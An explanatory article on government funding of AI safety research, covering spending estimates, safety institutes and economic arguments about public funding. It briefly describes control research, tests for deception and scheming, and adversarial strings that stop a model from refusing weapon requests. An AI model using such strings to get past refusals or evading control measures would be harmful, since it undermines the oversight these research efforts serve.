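# Government funding of AI safety research, and what leaders' statements on AI risk have led to

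## What AI safety research is, who pays for it, and the steps from a speech to a grant

Government funding of AI safety research is public spending on work meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, by accident or through misuse. For most of the field's history, AI companies, charities and universities, from their ordinary budgets, paid for this work. Since 2023, around ten governments have founded institutes or programmes for it, in some cases soon after a head of government spoke publicly about the technology's dangers. How much money reaches researchers depends on each country's budget process, and estimates of the amount depend on what counts as safety research.

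### The branches of the field

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Its best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

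Interpretability research studies what happens inside the network. Researchers typically record its internal activity while it processes true and false sentences, fit a simple classifier to the recordings, and check whether the classifier can flag false answers in a new setting. Robustness research looks for inputs that break a system's intended behaviour, such as a string of apparently meaningless characters that stops a model from refusing a request for weapon instructions, and for training methods that make the system resist them. Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves, often before release. An evaluator might give a model a computer on a sealed network and count how many steps of a cyberattack it completes without help. Researchers in a newer branch, control, assume that alignment may have failed. For example, they have a weaker model that the developers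 trust check the code a stronger model writes and pass suspicious parts to a person.

Interpretability is the largest branch of AI safety research by number of conference papers. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, accepted 2,328 safety papers between 2019 and mid-2026, going by an automated reading of titles and abstracts. Of these, 657 dealt with interpretability, 457 with alignment training, 55 with tests for dangerous capabilities and 9 with control. The count leaves out reports and blog posts, where much safety work appears.

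AI safety research has no clear boundary. Training on human feedback is hard to classify because it steers a model away from harmful answers, but it also turned raw language models into assistants that people would pay for. Making a chatbot invent fewer facts improves the product and also prevents harm when someone relies on it for medical advice. Cybersecurity overlaps with the field too, since guarding a model's files against theft takes the same staff and methods as guarding any other valuable file. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how a lab divides its computing power, notes that safety research is hard to tell from capability research and that legitimate safety work can make models more capable.

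The line between safety and capabilities research has started to matter for policy. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every computing job so that outsiders can see how much computing goes to capabilities, and it includes a supplement on where capabilities research ends. A public funder faces the same question whenever it writes a call for proposals. If it defines safety research broadly, it may pay for product improvements that a company would have made anyway.

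### What companies, charities and governments spend

Company spending is the hardest to see, so outsiders estimate it from computing time, headcount or publications. The most direct figure comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its research and development computing between 13 and 20 July 2026. The figure covers one week at one company, whose own staff or tools classified the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the post that introduced these metrics, adds that the company would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace. Computing time is also a poor proxy for effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese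 news report on the post, repeats Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs far less computing time than training a frontier model does.

Such percentages depend heavily on what they are a share of. In a worked example, Gan assumes that a lab puts 5% of its computing into safety, 50% into capability research and 45% into serving customers. The 5% is a share of all computing, so it is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 6%. Counting only research computing, the safety share in Gan's example is about 9%. Gan also cites higher figures from past promises and demands. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing it had secured by then to superintelligence alignment over four years, and a group of scientists in 2024 called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

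Safety accounts for a small share of lab staff, as it does of computing. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column, likened investment in safety roles to a rounding error beside spending on more powerful systems. According to a summary of the column on the website Mentat, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff at four labs, or 3.4% of a workforce of more than 11,000, with around 200 of them at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If each cost an employer between $500,000 and $1 million a year, the payroll would be roughly $190 million to $370 million. Computing would add $60 million for every billion dollars of research computing if Anthropic's 6% held elsewhere.

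Publications are a weaker guide. *How much of AI labs research is safety* uses a language model to sort the titles of the labs' research outputs into safety, capabilities and other work. Google DeepMind's titles come from an index of papers, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's come from posts on their websites, so differences between the labs partly reflect what each chooses to publicise.

Charitable funding is easier to count. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest compiled in mid-2026, lists eleven funders whose entries add up to about $550 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and financed mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total.

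The 2025 total is based largely on published grants and leaves out any that Coefficient Giving did not publish. The 2026 total is a forecast and is partly guesswork. The *Bulletin* estimated $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, by doubling the increase in a running total on Longview's website over the first half of the year. It estimated $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation from $130 million in grants already announced and a plan to give away $1 billion across all the causes the foundation supports. Four funders make up about 95% of the 2026 total, so if one of them changed its plans, the total would change more than it would from any correction to the smaller entries. Some money is also counted twice because the funders give to one another.

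A good part of this money pays for things other than research, such as policy work and training courses. The OpenAI Foundation's programme also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The estimate is based on a list of known organisations, and the author conceded that the list had missed some after readers named others. If charitable money was split in the same proportion as staff, about $300 million of the 2025 total would have gone to technical research, but the true figure could be much higher or lower.

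Some safety research is missing from all of these totals. Of 954 safety papers from the first two of the three big conferences in 2026, only 150 had a visible link to a known safety organisation or funder. University salaries and general research grants presumably paid for many of the rest, and some of that is public money that no government labels as safety spending.

Governments publish budgets separately for each institution. Canada gave its safety institute CA$50 million over five years, and Australia gave its institute A$29.9 million over four. Singapore's receives S$10 million a year, and South Korea tentatively budgeted 10 to 20 billion won a year for its own. Together, these four budgets total roughly $25 million to $35 million a year. The British programme opened with £100 million, and the American institute received $10 million in March 2024. Even if all the British money were spent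 in one year, the six opening budgets would total less than $200 million for that year. This total omits France, Japan, India, the European Union and grants from national science agencies, but it includes work on standards that a strict definition of research would exclude.

The visible spending on AI safety research for 2026 thus comes to a little over $2 billion, not counting companies' computing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI developers have announced investments of hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres. If that means $200 billion, the lowest reading, safety spending is about 1% of the data centre figure. The comparison is rough, because the announcements cover several years of construction and the safety figure covers one year of salaries and grants. A small share also does not prove that safety research is neglected,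 since research costs less than buildings full of chips. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives a reason to suspect neglect: a company bears the upfront cost of exploratory safety research, while its rivals share in the results.

### The forms public money takes

A university grant is the most familiar form of government funding. An agency such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) publishes a call for proposals, outside reviewers rank them, and the winners receive money for several years. Grants reach many researchers and fund the training of students, but they are slow, and academics rarely get access to unreleased models.

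An in-house institute puts scientists on the government payroll. It can handle classified material and negotiate with companies for access, and it has to compete with those companies for staff.

A government can give researchers computing time instead of money by buying or renting chips and letting them apply for hours of use. This helps because experiments on large models can cost more than the salaries of the people who run them. With a prize, the government pays only for a result. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, ran one from 2023 to 2025 for AI systems that find and repair software flaws, an area where AI safety and cybersecurity overlap. Contracts suit work that officials can specify in advance, such as a set of tests for whether a model helps with making pathogens, so they are a poor fit for open-ended research.

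### From statement to spending

A senior statement is a public speech, interview, order or official text by a head of government, minister or ruling party body. It provides no money by itself. In the United States, getting from a statement to a grant involves two kinds of law. An authorisation permits a programme and may name a spending level. An appropriation provides the money, and Congress can authorise a large sum but appropriate a small one or none. In Britain the government controls both steps, because the House of Commons almost never alters ministers' spending plans. British programmes tend to lose their money before the plans reach the Commons, in negotiation with the Treasury, or afterwards, when a department moves funds during the year.

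| Stage | United States | United Kingdom | Where money can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Speech, interview or executive order | Speech or white paper | The text names no sum and no responsible body |
| Announced sum | President's budget request or agency announcement | Spending Review or ministerial announcement | The sum repeats older money, spans many years or covers a wider field |
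| Authorisation | Authorising act | Act giving a department power to spend; standing research powers often suffice | The named level binds nobody |
| Appropriation | Annual appropriations act | Supply Estimates, then a Supply and Appropriation Act | Legislators provide less, or provide a broad total with no line for safety |
| Award | Obligation: the agency signs a grant or contract | Award by UK Research and Innovation or a department | The call drifts towards other topics, or too few good proposals arrive |
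| Spending | Outlay | Outturn | Hiring runs late, a new government cancels grants, or unspent funds lapse |

The announced sum deserves the most suspicion, because it may include money that was already allotted. The initial budget of India's new safety institute, for example, may come from 20 crore rupees (200 million) that the government had already allotted to the safety pillar of its national AI programme. Safety can also be a minor item in a much larger package. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes governments investing in infrastructure, data, talent and models of their own, and a headline figure for "AI" may cover all of that. If a minister announces £100 million over five years and £40 million of it was already in the department's plans, the new money is £60 million, or £12 million a year, before the department pays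 its own staff to run the programme.

Money lost at later steps attracts less notice. When Congress has not passed spending bills by the start of the fiscal year on 1 October, a stopgap law usually holds agencies at the previous year's level and bars new programmes. American agencies must commit most research money within a year or two or lose it, and British departments can carry over only a limited amount of unspent money past the end of March. Money that reaches a laboratory may still pay for little extra research if the laboratory relabels a project it had already planned. Economists use the word additionality for research that would not have happened without the public money.

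Long delays also make it harder to trace a grant back to a speech. An American president who speaks in the summer can put a programme into the next winter's budget request. Congress may fund it the following autumn or some months later, and the agency then needs most of a year to run a competition. Two years can pass before a researcher starts work, and another president may hold office by then. A government that uses existing funds can move much faster.

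### State-backed AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a state-backed organisation that evaluates advanced AI models and works on ways to make them safe. Some, including the British, Canadian and Australian ones, are part of a ministry. Singapore's belongs to Nanyang Technological University, and South Korea's to a public research institute for electronics. Japan's employs about 23 people within an agency that promotes information technology. Most are not regulators. The EU AI Office, which belongs to their international network, is the clear exception, because it can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

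The first two institutes date from November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The British government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, founded that April, into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), and the United States created a counterpart inside its standards agency, NIST. Japan followed in February 2024. At a second summit in Seoul that May, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link such bodies in a network, though several members had not yet founded one. Canada and South Korea opened theirs in November 2024, France followed in January 2025, and Australia announced its own in November 2025. The members have done some technical work together, including an exercise in July 2025 on testing AI agents for leaks of sensitive information and for cybersecurity risks.

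The British and American institutes and the network have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The network has been the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025, with the British institute as coordinator.

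A country's AI safety institute is separate from its budget for safety research. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which compares countries' arrangements, checks separately for a national safety research body or programme and for dedicated government funding. Kenya, the only African state in the international network of AI safety institutes, joined before it had announced any details of an institute.

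## The case for public funding

The main argument for public funding is that companies will pay for less AI safety research than society would want, because a company that funds a study bears the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit. Economists use the same argument to defend public grants for basic science. Justifying a budget also requires evidence that useful projects lack funding and some estimate of how much those projects are worth.

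### Why companies may do too little

When an AI developer does safety research, its rivals receive part of the benefit. Suppose a developer finds a reliable way to tell when a model's answer contradicts the model's internal representations. Competitors can copy the method cheaply if the developer publishes it, and employees who change jobs take the idea with them even if the developer keeps it secret. Economists find such spillovers more often with algorithms and other intangible assets than with machines or buildings, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a law article whose author works for an AI insurance company.

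Safety research also benefits people who never deal with the company that does it. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, most of the people who fall ill will not be the developer's customers. Courts could order the developer to pay damages, but it cannot pay more than its assets and insurance. Beyond that point, a worse disaster costs the company nothing extra, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to be careful.

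A lab that assigns researchers and chips to safety has fewer for its next model, and a rival that releases first may keep the customers. In an interview with Gilson (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab reasons that the others will race whatever it does, and that it might be more careful than they are, so it races too.

Some evidence suggests that companies neglect safety in practice. The insurance article cites reports that labs rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and that OpenAI disbanded its team working on controlling superhuman systems. It also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted society to give safety research more priority. When the question listed biased decisions among the examples of safety research, about as many respondents wanted more priority, but fewer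 chose "much more". The article interprets this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the most neglected, but a change of wording is weak evidence for that. Respondents also didn't have to give up anything to ask for more research, and the question didn't specify who should pay for it.

Companies fund safety work that improves their products. They have refined reinforcement learning from human feedback for years without subsidy, because customers prefer a model that follows instructions. The market-failure argument is therefore weak for improvements to established techniques, but stronger for exploratory work with no foreseeable product and for research on disasters that would mostly hurt people outside the company.

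### A worked example

Suppose a study costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of five firms and 30 to the public, for a total value of 50. A firm that paid for it alone would spend 10 and get back 4, so no firm does, and the study never happens. If the government offers 6 to whichever firm runs the study, that firm pays the remaining 4 and breaks even. A slightly larger grant gives the firm a reason to go ahead, and the public gains 30 for little more than 6.

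The five firms could also fund the study without the government. It is worth 20 to them together, or 4 each, so each could contribute 2 and come out ahead by 2. But a firm that doesn't contribute still gets its 4. Three firms paying 3.33 each would still gain, while two paying 5 each would lose. The study therefore needs at least three contributors, and every firm would rather be one of the two that stay out.

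Uncertainty makes such deals harder. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites climate experiments in which players could avert a disaster by contributing enough to a common fund. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much was enough, even among players who understood the stakes. Mengesha applies the result to planning for AI emergencies, but firms deciding on a joint research fund would be just as unsure what the others will do and how much research is enough.

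A consortium also fails when most of the benefit goes to outsiders. Suppose the study is worth only 1 to each of the five firms but still 30 to the public. The firms' combined gain is now 5, which is less than the cost, so they would refuse to fund the study even if they cooperated perfectly. The case for public funding is strongest here, since a joint venture can sometimes handle spillovers between firms. The insurance article proposes compulsory insurance partly because a single insurer for the industry could also fund shared research.

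If the study is worth 12 to one of the firms, that firm will run it without a grant and gain 2 after the cost of 10. If the government pays it 6, the firm gains 8, but the public would have had the same study without paying, so the grant has no additionality. Officials cannot see whether a firm values a study at 4 or at 12, and a firm that wants the grant has a reason to say 4. Officials can reduce this problem by choosing topics with little commercial use or by funding researchers outside the firms. Economists disagree about how often research subsidies replace private money.

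### Incentives in an AI supply chain

The example treats the firms as equals, but in much of the AI industry one company sells access to a model and others build products on it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled who would pay for safety when there is one upstream provider and at least two downstream firms competing for the same customers. In one illustration, the downstream firms are travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers but the provider's does not.

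The players move in a fixed order:

1. The provider decides how much data to collect for safety training.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add with data of its own.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

Every player maximises profit and foresees the later steps. A downstream firm's cost per unit of output is

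c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the provider's safety data and k is the firm's own. The term a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets how expensive accidents are, and β sets how quickly extra data makes them rarer. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because general data from the provider helps a travel agency less than the agency's own records do.

The provider pays nothing when accidents happen, so it invests in safety only because it can charge a higher fee for a model that saves the firms money. But it pays for all of the data and gets only a share of that saving through bargaining. Suppose the firms pay a flat subscription, the provider gets half of the gain, and ρ is one half. Tsoy's formulas then imply that, as long as the firms are still adding data of their own, the provider collects about a quarter of the data that would maximise the whole industry's profit. The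 firms would be better off if they jointly paid it to collect more, but each bargains alone.

Downstream competition has the opposite effect. An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its costs, cuts its prices and takes customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the agency but only a transfer within the industry. With five firms selling moderately similar products (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), a firm gains about 2.3 times as much from lowering its own costs as the industry does. Downstream firms therefore invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit. With five firms, they invest more than would be best for firms and customers together only when similarity exceeds about 0.59. Stronger competition also reduces the profit on each sale, which leaves a firm with less to gain from making its product safer.

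These results complicate the case for subsidies. Each firm has a target for total safety and adds enough to the provider's supply to reach it. If a government subsidises the provider while the firms are still adding to its supply, they cut their own effort by the same amount and the product ends up no safer. The subsidy may still spare five firms from each collecting similar data. To raise total safety, the government would have to subsidise the firms, or subsidise the provider once the provider's data alone exceed what the firms would have wanted.

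Tsoy also examined safety standards and fines, which raise investment without public money but reduce profits. Very strict rules could drive the provider out of the market. Shifting existing liability from the firms to the provider changes nothing, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, and the government could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

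Tsoy's model covers everyday failures such as toxic output and bad advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. Its main measure of welfare also leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers, although an appendix adds it. Companies have the most reason to invest in preventing everyday failures, since angry customers leave, but the provider in the model can still invest too little. The paper contains no data from real companies, so the size of the shortfall is an open question.

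### Whether useful projects are waiting

A shortage of private money matters only if more money would produce useful results. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers whether it would. The survey divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 people, most of whom had written papers in those areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people responded, about 10%. Roughly half of those who gave their background were academics, and one worked mainly for a government.

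Respondents chose the areas they knew and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with two statements about each. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to rank the areas. The table shows the five highest-ranked areas, the one with the most ratings, and the one with the largest gap between the two scores.

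| Area | Importance | Tractability | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3 and 4 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 and 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 and 4 |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 and 9 |
| Tests of cyberattack ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 and 4 |
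| Detecting hidden abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 and 16 |
| Access control and hardening of interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 and 4 |

All but one respondent rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales. Giving $10 million to each of the fifteen areas that O'Brien and colleagues list as most promising would cost $150 million over two years. The governments that have founded safety institutes could easily afford that $75 million a year.

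The survey is better evidence on priorities than on the need for money. Its organisers recruited people who had published in these areas and asked them whether more funding for the areas they knew would do good. One would expect almost any group of researchers to agree nearly unanimously. The order of the top few areas also means little, since one more response could change an average based on three. Two of the fifteen promising areas fall short of the organisers' own cut-off of 4 for tractability. The broader finding that respondents rated practical testing and monitoring above theory is more credible, because it holds for areas with many ratings, such as detecting hidden abilities, as well as for those with few.

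That pattern partly matches the market-failure argument. Testing whether a model can help someone make pathogens protects the public but does little to sell the model, so a company may not do it. Access control fits the argument less well. Respondents thought it important but too large a job for $10 million, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest governments could provide the larger sums. But companies already have a strong commercial reason to keep intruders out of their systems, so public money for access control may pay for work they would have done anyway.

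Some respondents had reservations about the top-ranked areas. One worried that research on forecasting new abilities would also help developers create them. Others wanted more money for tools that monitor AI agents, but preferred funding that kept them outside direct government control because such tools resemble surveillance.

### Putting a price on catastrophe

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies the method that US agencies use for road safety and air pollution. The agencies infer that preventing one death is worth about $10 million, based on what people pay to avoid small risks. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year. Jones also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk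 of about 0.3%, but concedes that nobody knows whether this was the right amount.

In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction from AI. The risk comes once, at the end of a period of, say, ten years. The person should keep spending until the last dollar gives up as much enjoyment now as it adds in expected future life. That condition gives

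s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income to spend, δ is the risk of extinction, and v is the value of the person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. The term η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With an η of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 0.018, so the person should spend about 1.8% of income.

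The full calculation needs a formula for how the risk falls as spending x rises:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Spending can remove only a share φ of the starting risk δ₀, with diminishing returns, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, the starting risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Jones finds that the best policy under these assumptions is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The next table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

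| Assumption changed from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Starting risk 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable, instead of 50% | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk, instead of 50% | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3 |
| The risk comes after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 |

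Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from ranges around the baseline. Average spending was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in about 33%, typically because the risk was low or money did little to reduce it. Jones gave no weight to future generations in any of these runs.

However, the percentages do not fit the draft's other numbers. Jones estimates that people would give up about 60% of one year's GDP to eliminate all the removable risk. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP and eliminate only two-thirds of that risk. The discrepancy appears to arise because the calculation uses ten years of spending for the fall in risk but only one year of lost consumption for the cost.

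A check in dollars gives the same result. On the baseline assumptions, spending a full year's GDP, $85,000 per person, lowers each person's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. The first dollars spent are more effective than the average, but each still returns only about 40 cents in benefits. When both sides of the calculation cover ten years, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), the version published as a book chapter, still concludes that at least 1% of GDP a year is worth spending in most scenarios. Gilson reports this as more than $310 billion a year.

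The corrected result is not good evidence against spending either, because it depends on a guess about effectiveness. If spending a year's GDP eliminated a little over 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, some spending would be worthwhile. The result depends even more on how quickly returns diminish. In the baseline, the first dollar is only about 1.4 times as productive as the average dollar of a programme costing some $31 trillion, but returns to research usually fall much faster than that. A field that spends about $2 billion a year probably still has projects far more productive than anything the thirty-trillionth dollar would buy. If so, modest spending could be well worth it even though spending 15% of GDP would be absurd.

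### A smaller package

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether one particular package of spending would pay for itself, rather than what the ideal amount would be. The package would cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade and would address the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They wanted to show that the case for such spending does not depend on concern for distant generations, which many voters do not share.

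They began with published estimates of a 10% risk of an AI catastrophe over the next century, a 3% risk of an engineered pandemic and a 5% risk of a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, an American's risk of dying in one over the next decade is about 1%.

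Shulman and Thornley then assumed that the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

- Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points, which over 330 million people amounts to 181,500 lives.
- At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

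The package passes a cost-benefit test even if only the benefits to Americans alive today are counted, since they receive about 80% of the total. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. With that reduction, a central value of $11.8 million per life saved and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

The argument depends on the package lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points. To support that figure, they ask the reader to imagine many possible worlds that fit the evidence and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This relies on intuition, and other researchers' intuitions differ enormously. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points, about a twentieth as much. With that figure and the same cautious valuations,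 the benefit would be well below $100 billion and the package would fail a cost-benefit test. The government's range for the value of a life is much narrower, from about $7 million to $16.5 million, a factor of less than three. The most important assumption is therefore how much the spending would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured.

AI is also a small part of the package. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, about 3% of the itemised cost, and do not estimate how much of the reduction in risk would come from it. Most of the money would go to preparing for pandemics. That spending is easier to defend because a pandemic as bad as Covid-19 comes roughly once a century and preventing ordinary pandemics would repay the cost, whereas AI has no similar record of past disasters.

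On the same cautious valuations, spending $10 billion on AI safety would break even if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000. The best argument for a budget of this size is that such a small reduction would justify it, but no study could show that a programme had achieved one. Almost any project with a plausible story about preventing catastrophe would pass this test, including one that made matters worse by helping developers build stronger models sooner. The calculation supports spending billions on the problem but does not help officials choose between proposals, and a programme that passes may still do less good than another use of the same money.

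### A third of research budgets

In an October 2023 paper, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other leading researchers called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. A revised version, published in *Science* in May 2024, repeated the call.

The figure was a judgement about priorities, not the result of a calculation like those above. Its appeal is that safety spending would grow automatically as a company or government spent more on AI, and people would not have to agree on the probability of disaster. It would also be a large change. A third is more than five times Anthropic's 6% of research computing, although computing is only part of a research budget.

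A funder can meet a fixed share by relabeling its spending. "Ethical use" could cover studies of bias, privacy or the effect of chatbots on schools, all of which may deserve money but do little to prevent a catastrophe. A company could count the training that makes its assistant polite. The rule also rewards spending regardless of results, so a funder short of good proposals would have to pay for weak ones or miss the target. A fixed share is more useful for showing how far current budgets are from what these researchers consider adequate than for setting budgets.

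### Who checks the work

The case for public funding rests on conflicts of interest as well as the amount of research. A company that tests its own model gains from a favourable result. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers may have an incentive to understate what a model can do if high scores would trigger stricter rules. They suggest this is one reason large companies may put too little into detecting hidden dangerous abilities, though they note that some, including Anthropic, do work on it.

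Test results can mislead even without fraud. Bengio and colleagues report that the results of a red-team exercise, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, depend heavily on who the testers are, what instructions they receive, how many attempts they make and which tools the model can use. A developer in a hurry can choose a short test with few tools and truthfully report that it found nothing. Companies base release decisions partly on such tests, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone else to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. Public funding could pay for testers who lose nothing if a release is late.

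Publicly funded testers can still have conflicts of interest. A government institute that needs a company's permission to examine an unreleased model may hesitate to publish criticism for fear of losing access to the next one. Governments also want their national AI industries to succeed, and some are customers of the companies they test. A university or charity may be freer to speak, but private funding has conflicts too. The OpenAI Foundation, one of the largest funders in the field, owns a stake in OpenAI.

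The independence argument is also narrower than the argument from market failure. It supports paying outsiders to evaluate models and repeat companies' experiments, but it gives little reason to fund a new training technique, which anyone can test once it exists. It doesn't require taxpayer money either, because independence depends on the company having no say in who does the testing or whether they are hired again. A public body could charge developers a fee for each evaluation and choose the testers itself, which would appeal to those who think the companies should pay.

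## The case against, and for spending the money differently

### Making the developers pay

A government that wants AI companies to pay for safety can charge them a levy, hold them liable for the harm they cause, or make them buy insurance. Supporters argue that taxpayers should not bear the cost of a risk that companies take for profit.

A levy is the simplest option. American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their products since 1992, and AI developers could pay for tests and research in the same way. A 1% levy on $200 billion of data-centre investment would raise $2 billion over the several years in which companies will spend it. That is about as much as all the visible spending on safety research in 2026. But officials would still have to decide what research to fund, and they could choose as badly as they would with tax revenue. A flat levy also gives developers no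 reason to be careful, since reckless and cautious companies pay the same rate.

Liability gives AI developers a reason to be careful, but only until the damages exceed what they can pay. Cristian Trout therefore argues for compulsory insurance in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Insurance can create moral hazard, because a developer that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them. But Trout argues that the insurer then has a reason to supervise the developer. It can leave part of each loss with the developer, charge riskier developers more, inspect developers, refuse to cover those that ignore its standards, and fund safety research. Insurance reduces harm overall if these efforts prevent more harm than the moral hazard causes.

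Insurers often fail at this, as Trout acknowledges. Some have underpriced risks to win customers, and others have encouraged box-ticking that protected clients from lawsuits without making anyone safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout cites, see similar limits in cyber insurance. Trout tries to avoid these failures by proposing insurance that would cover only the catastrophes ordinary policies exclude. The proposal would push the few leading developers towards one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, and developers could not satisfy the mandate by insuring themselves through a subsidiary.

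Such an insurer would fund research that reduces its own payouts. It would gain nothing from preventing disaster losses above the policy limit, or harm that nobody can trace to one of its members. The argument for public research is strongest in those cases. The argument that companies should pay is most convincing for tests of their own models. A levy could fund exploratory research that benefits everyone, but a public body would still have to spend the money.

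### Displacing private money

The biochemist Terence Kealey argued in *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996) that government funding of science displaces more private money than it provides. If that held for AI safety, a public programme would reduce the field's total funding. Economists call such displacement crowding out, and the opposite effect, in which public money attracts private money, crowding in.

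It is hard to tell which of the two happens, because governments tend to fund promising fields that companies would have entered anyway. To find out, researchers need cases where a field received extra money for reasons unrelated to its promise.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, found such cases in the funding rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH review panels specialise by branch of science, while the institutes that hold the money specialise by disease. Each institute funds proposals largely in order of their rank within their own panels. One proposal can therefore be funded while an equally good one is rejected, depending on the other applications to each panel and how much money the institute has. As a result, some combinations of disease and science receive a windfall.

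Azoulay and colleagues then linked grants to the papers they produced, and those papers to patents held by drug and biotechnology companies. They estimated the net gain from an extra $10 million at 2.3 private patents in a 2015 working paper and at 2.7 in the published article, which is roughly one patent for every $4 million either way. A net gain means that the grants did more than replace inventions companies would have made themselves.

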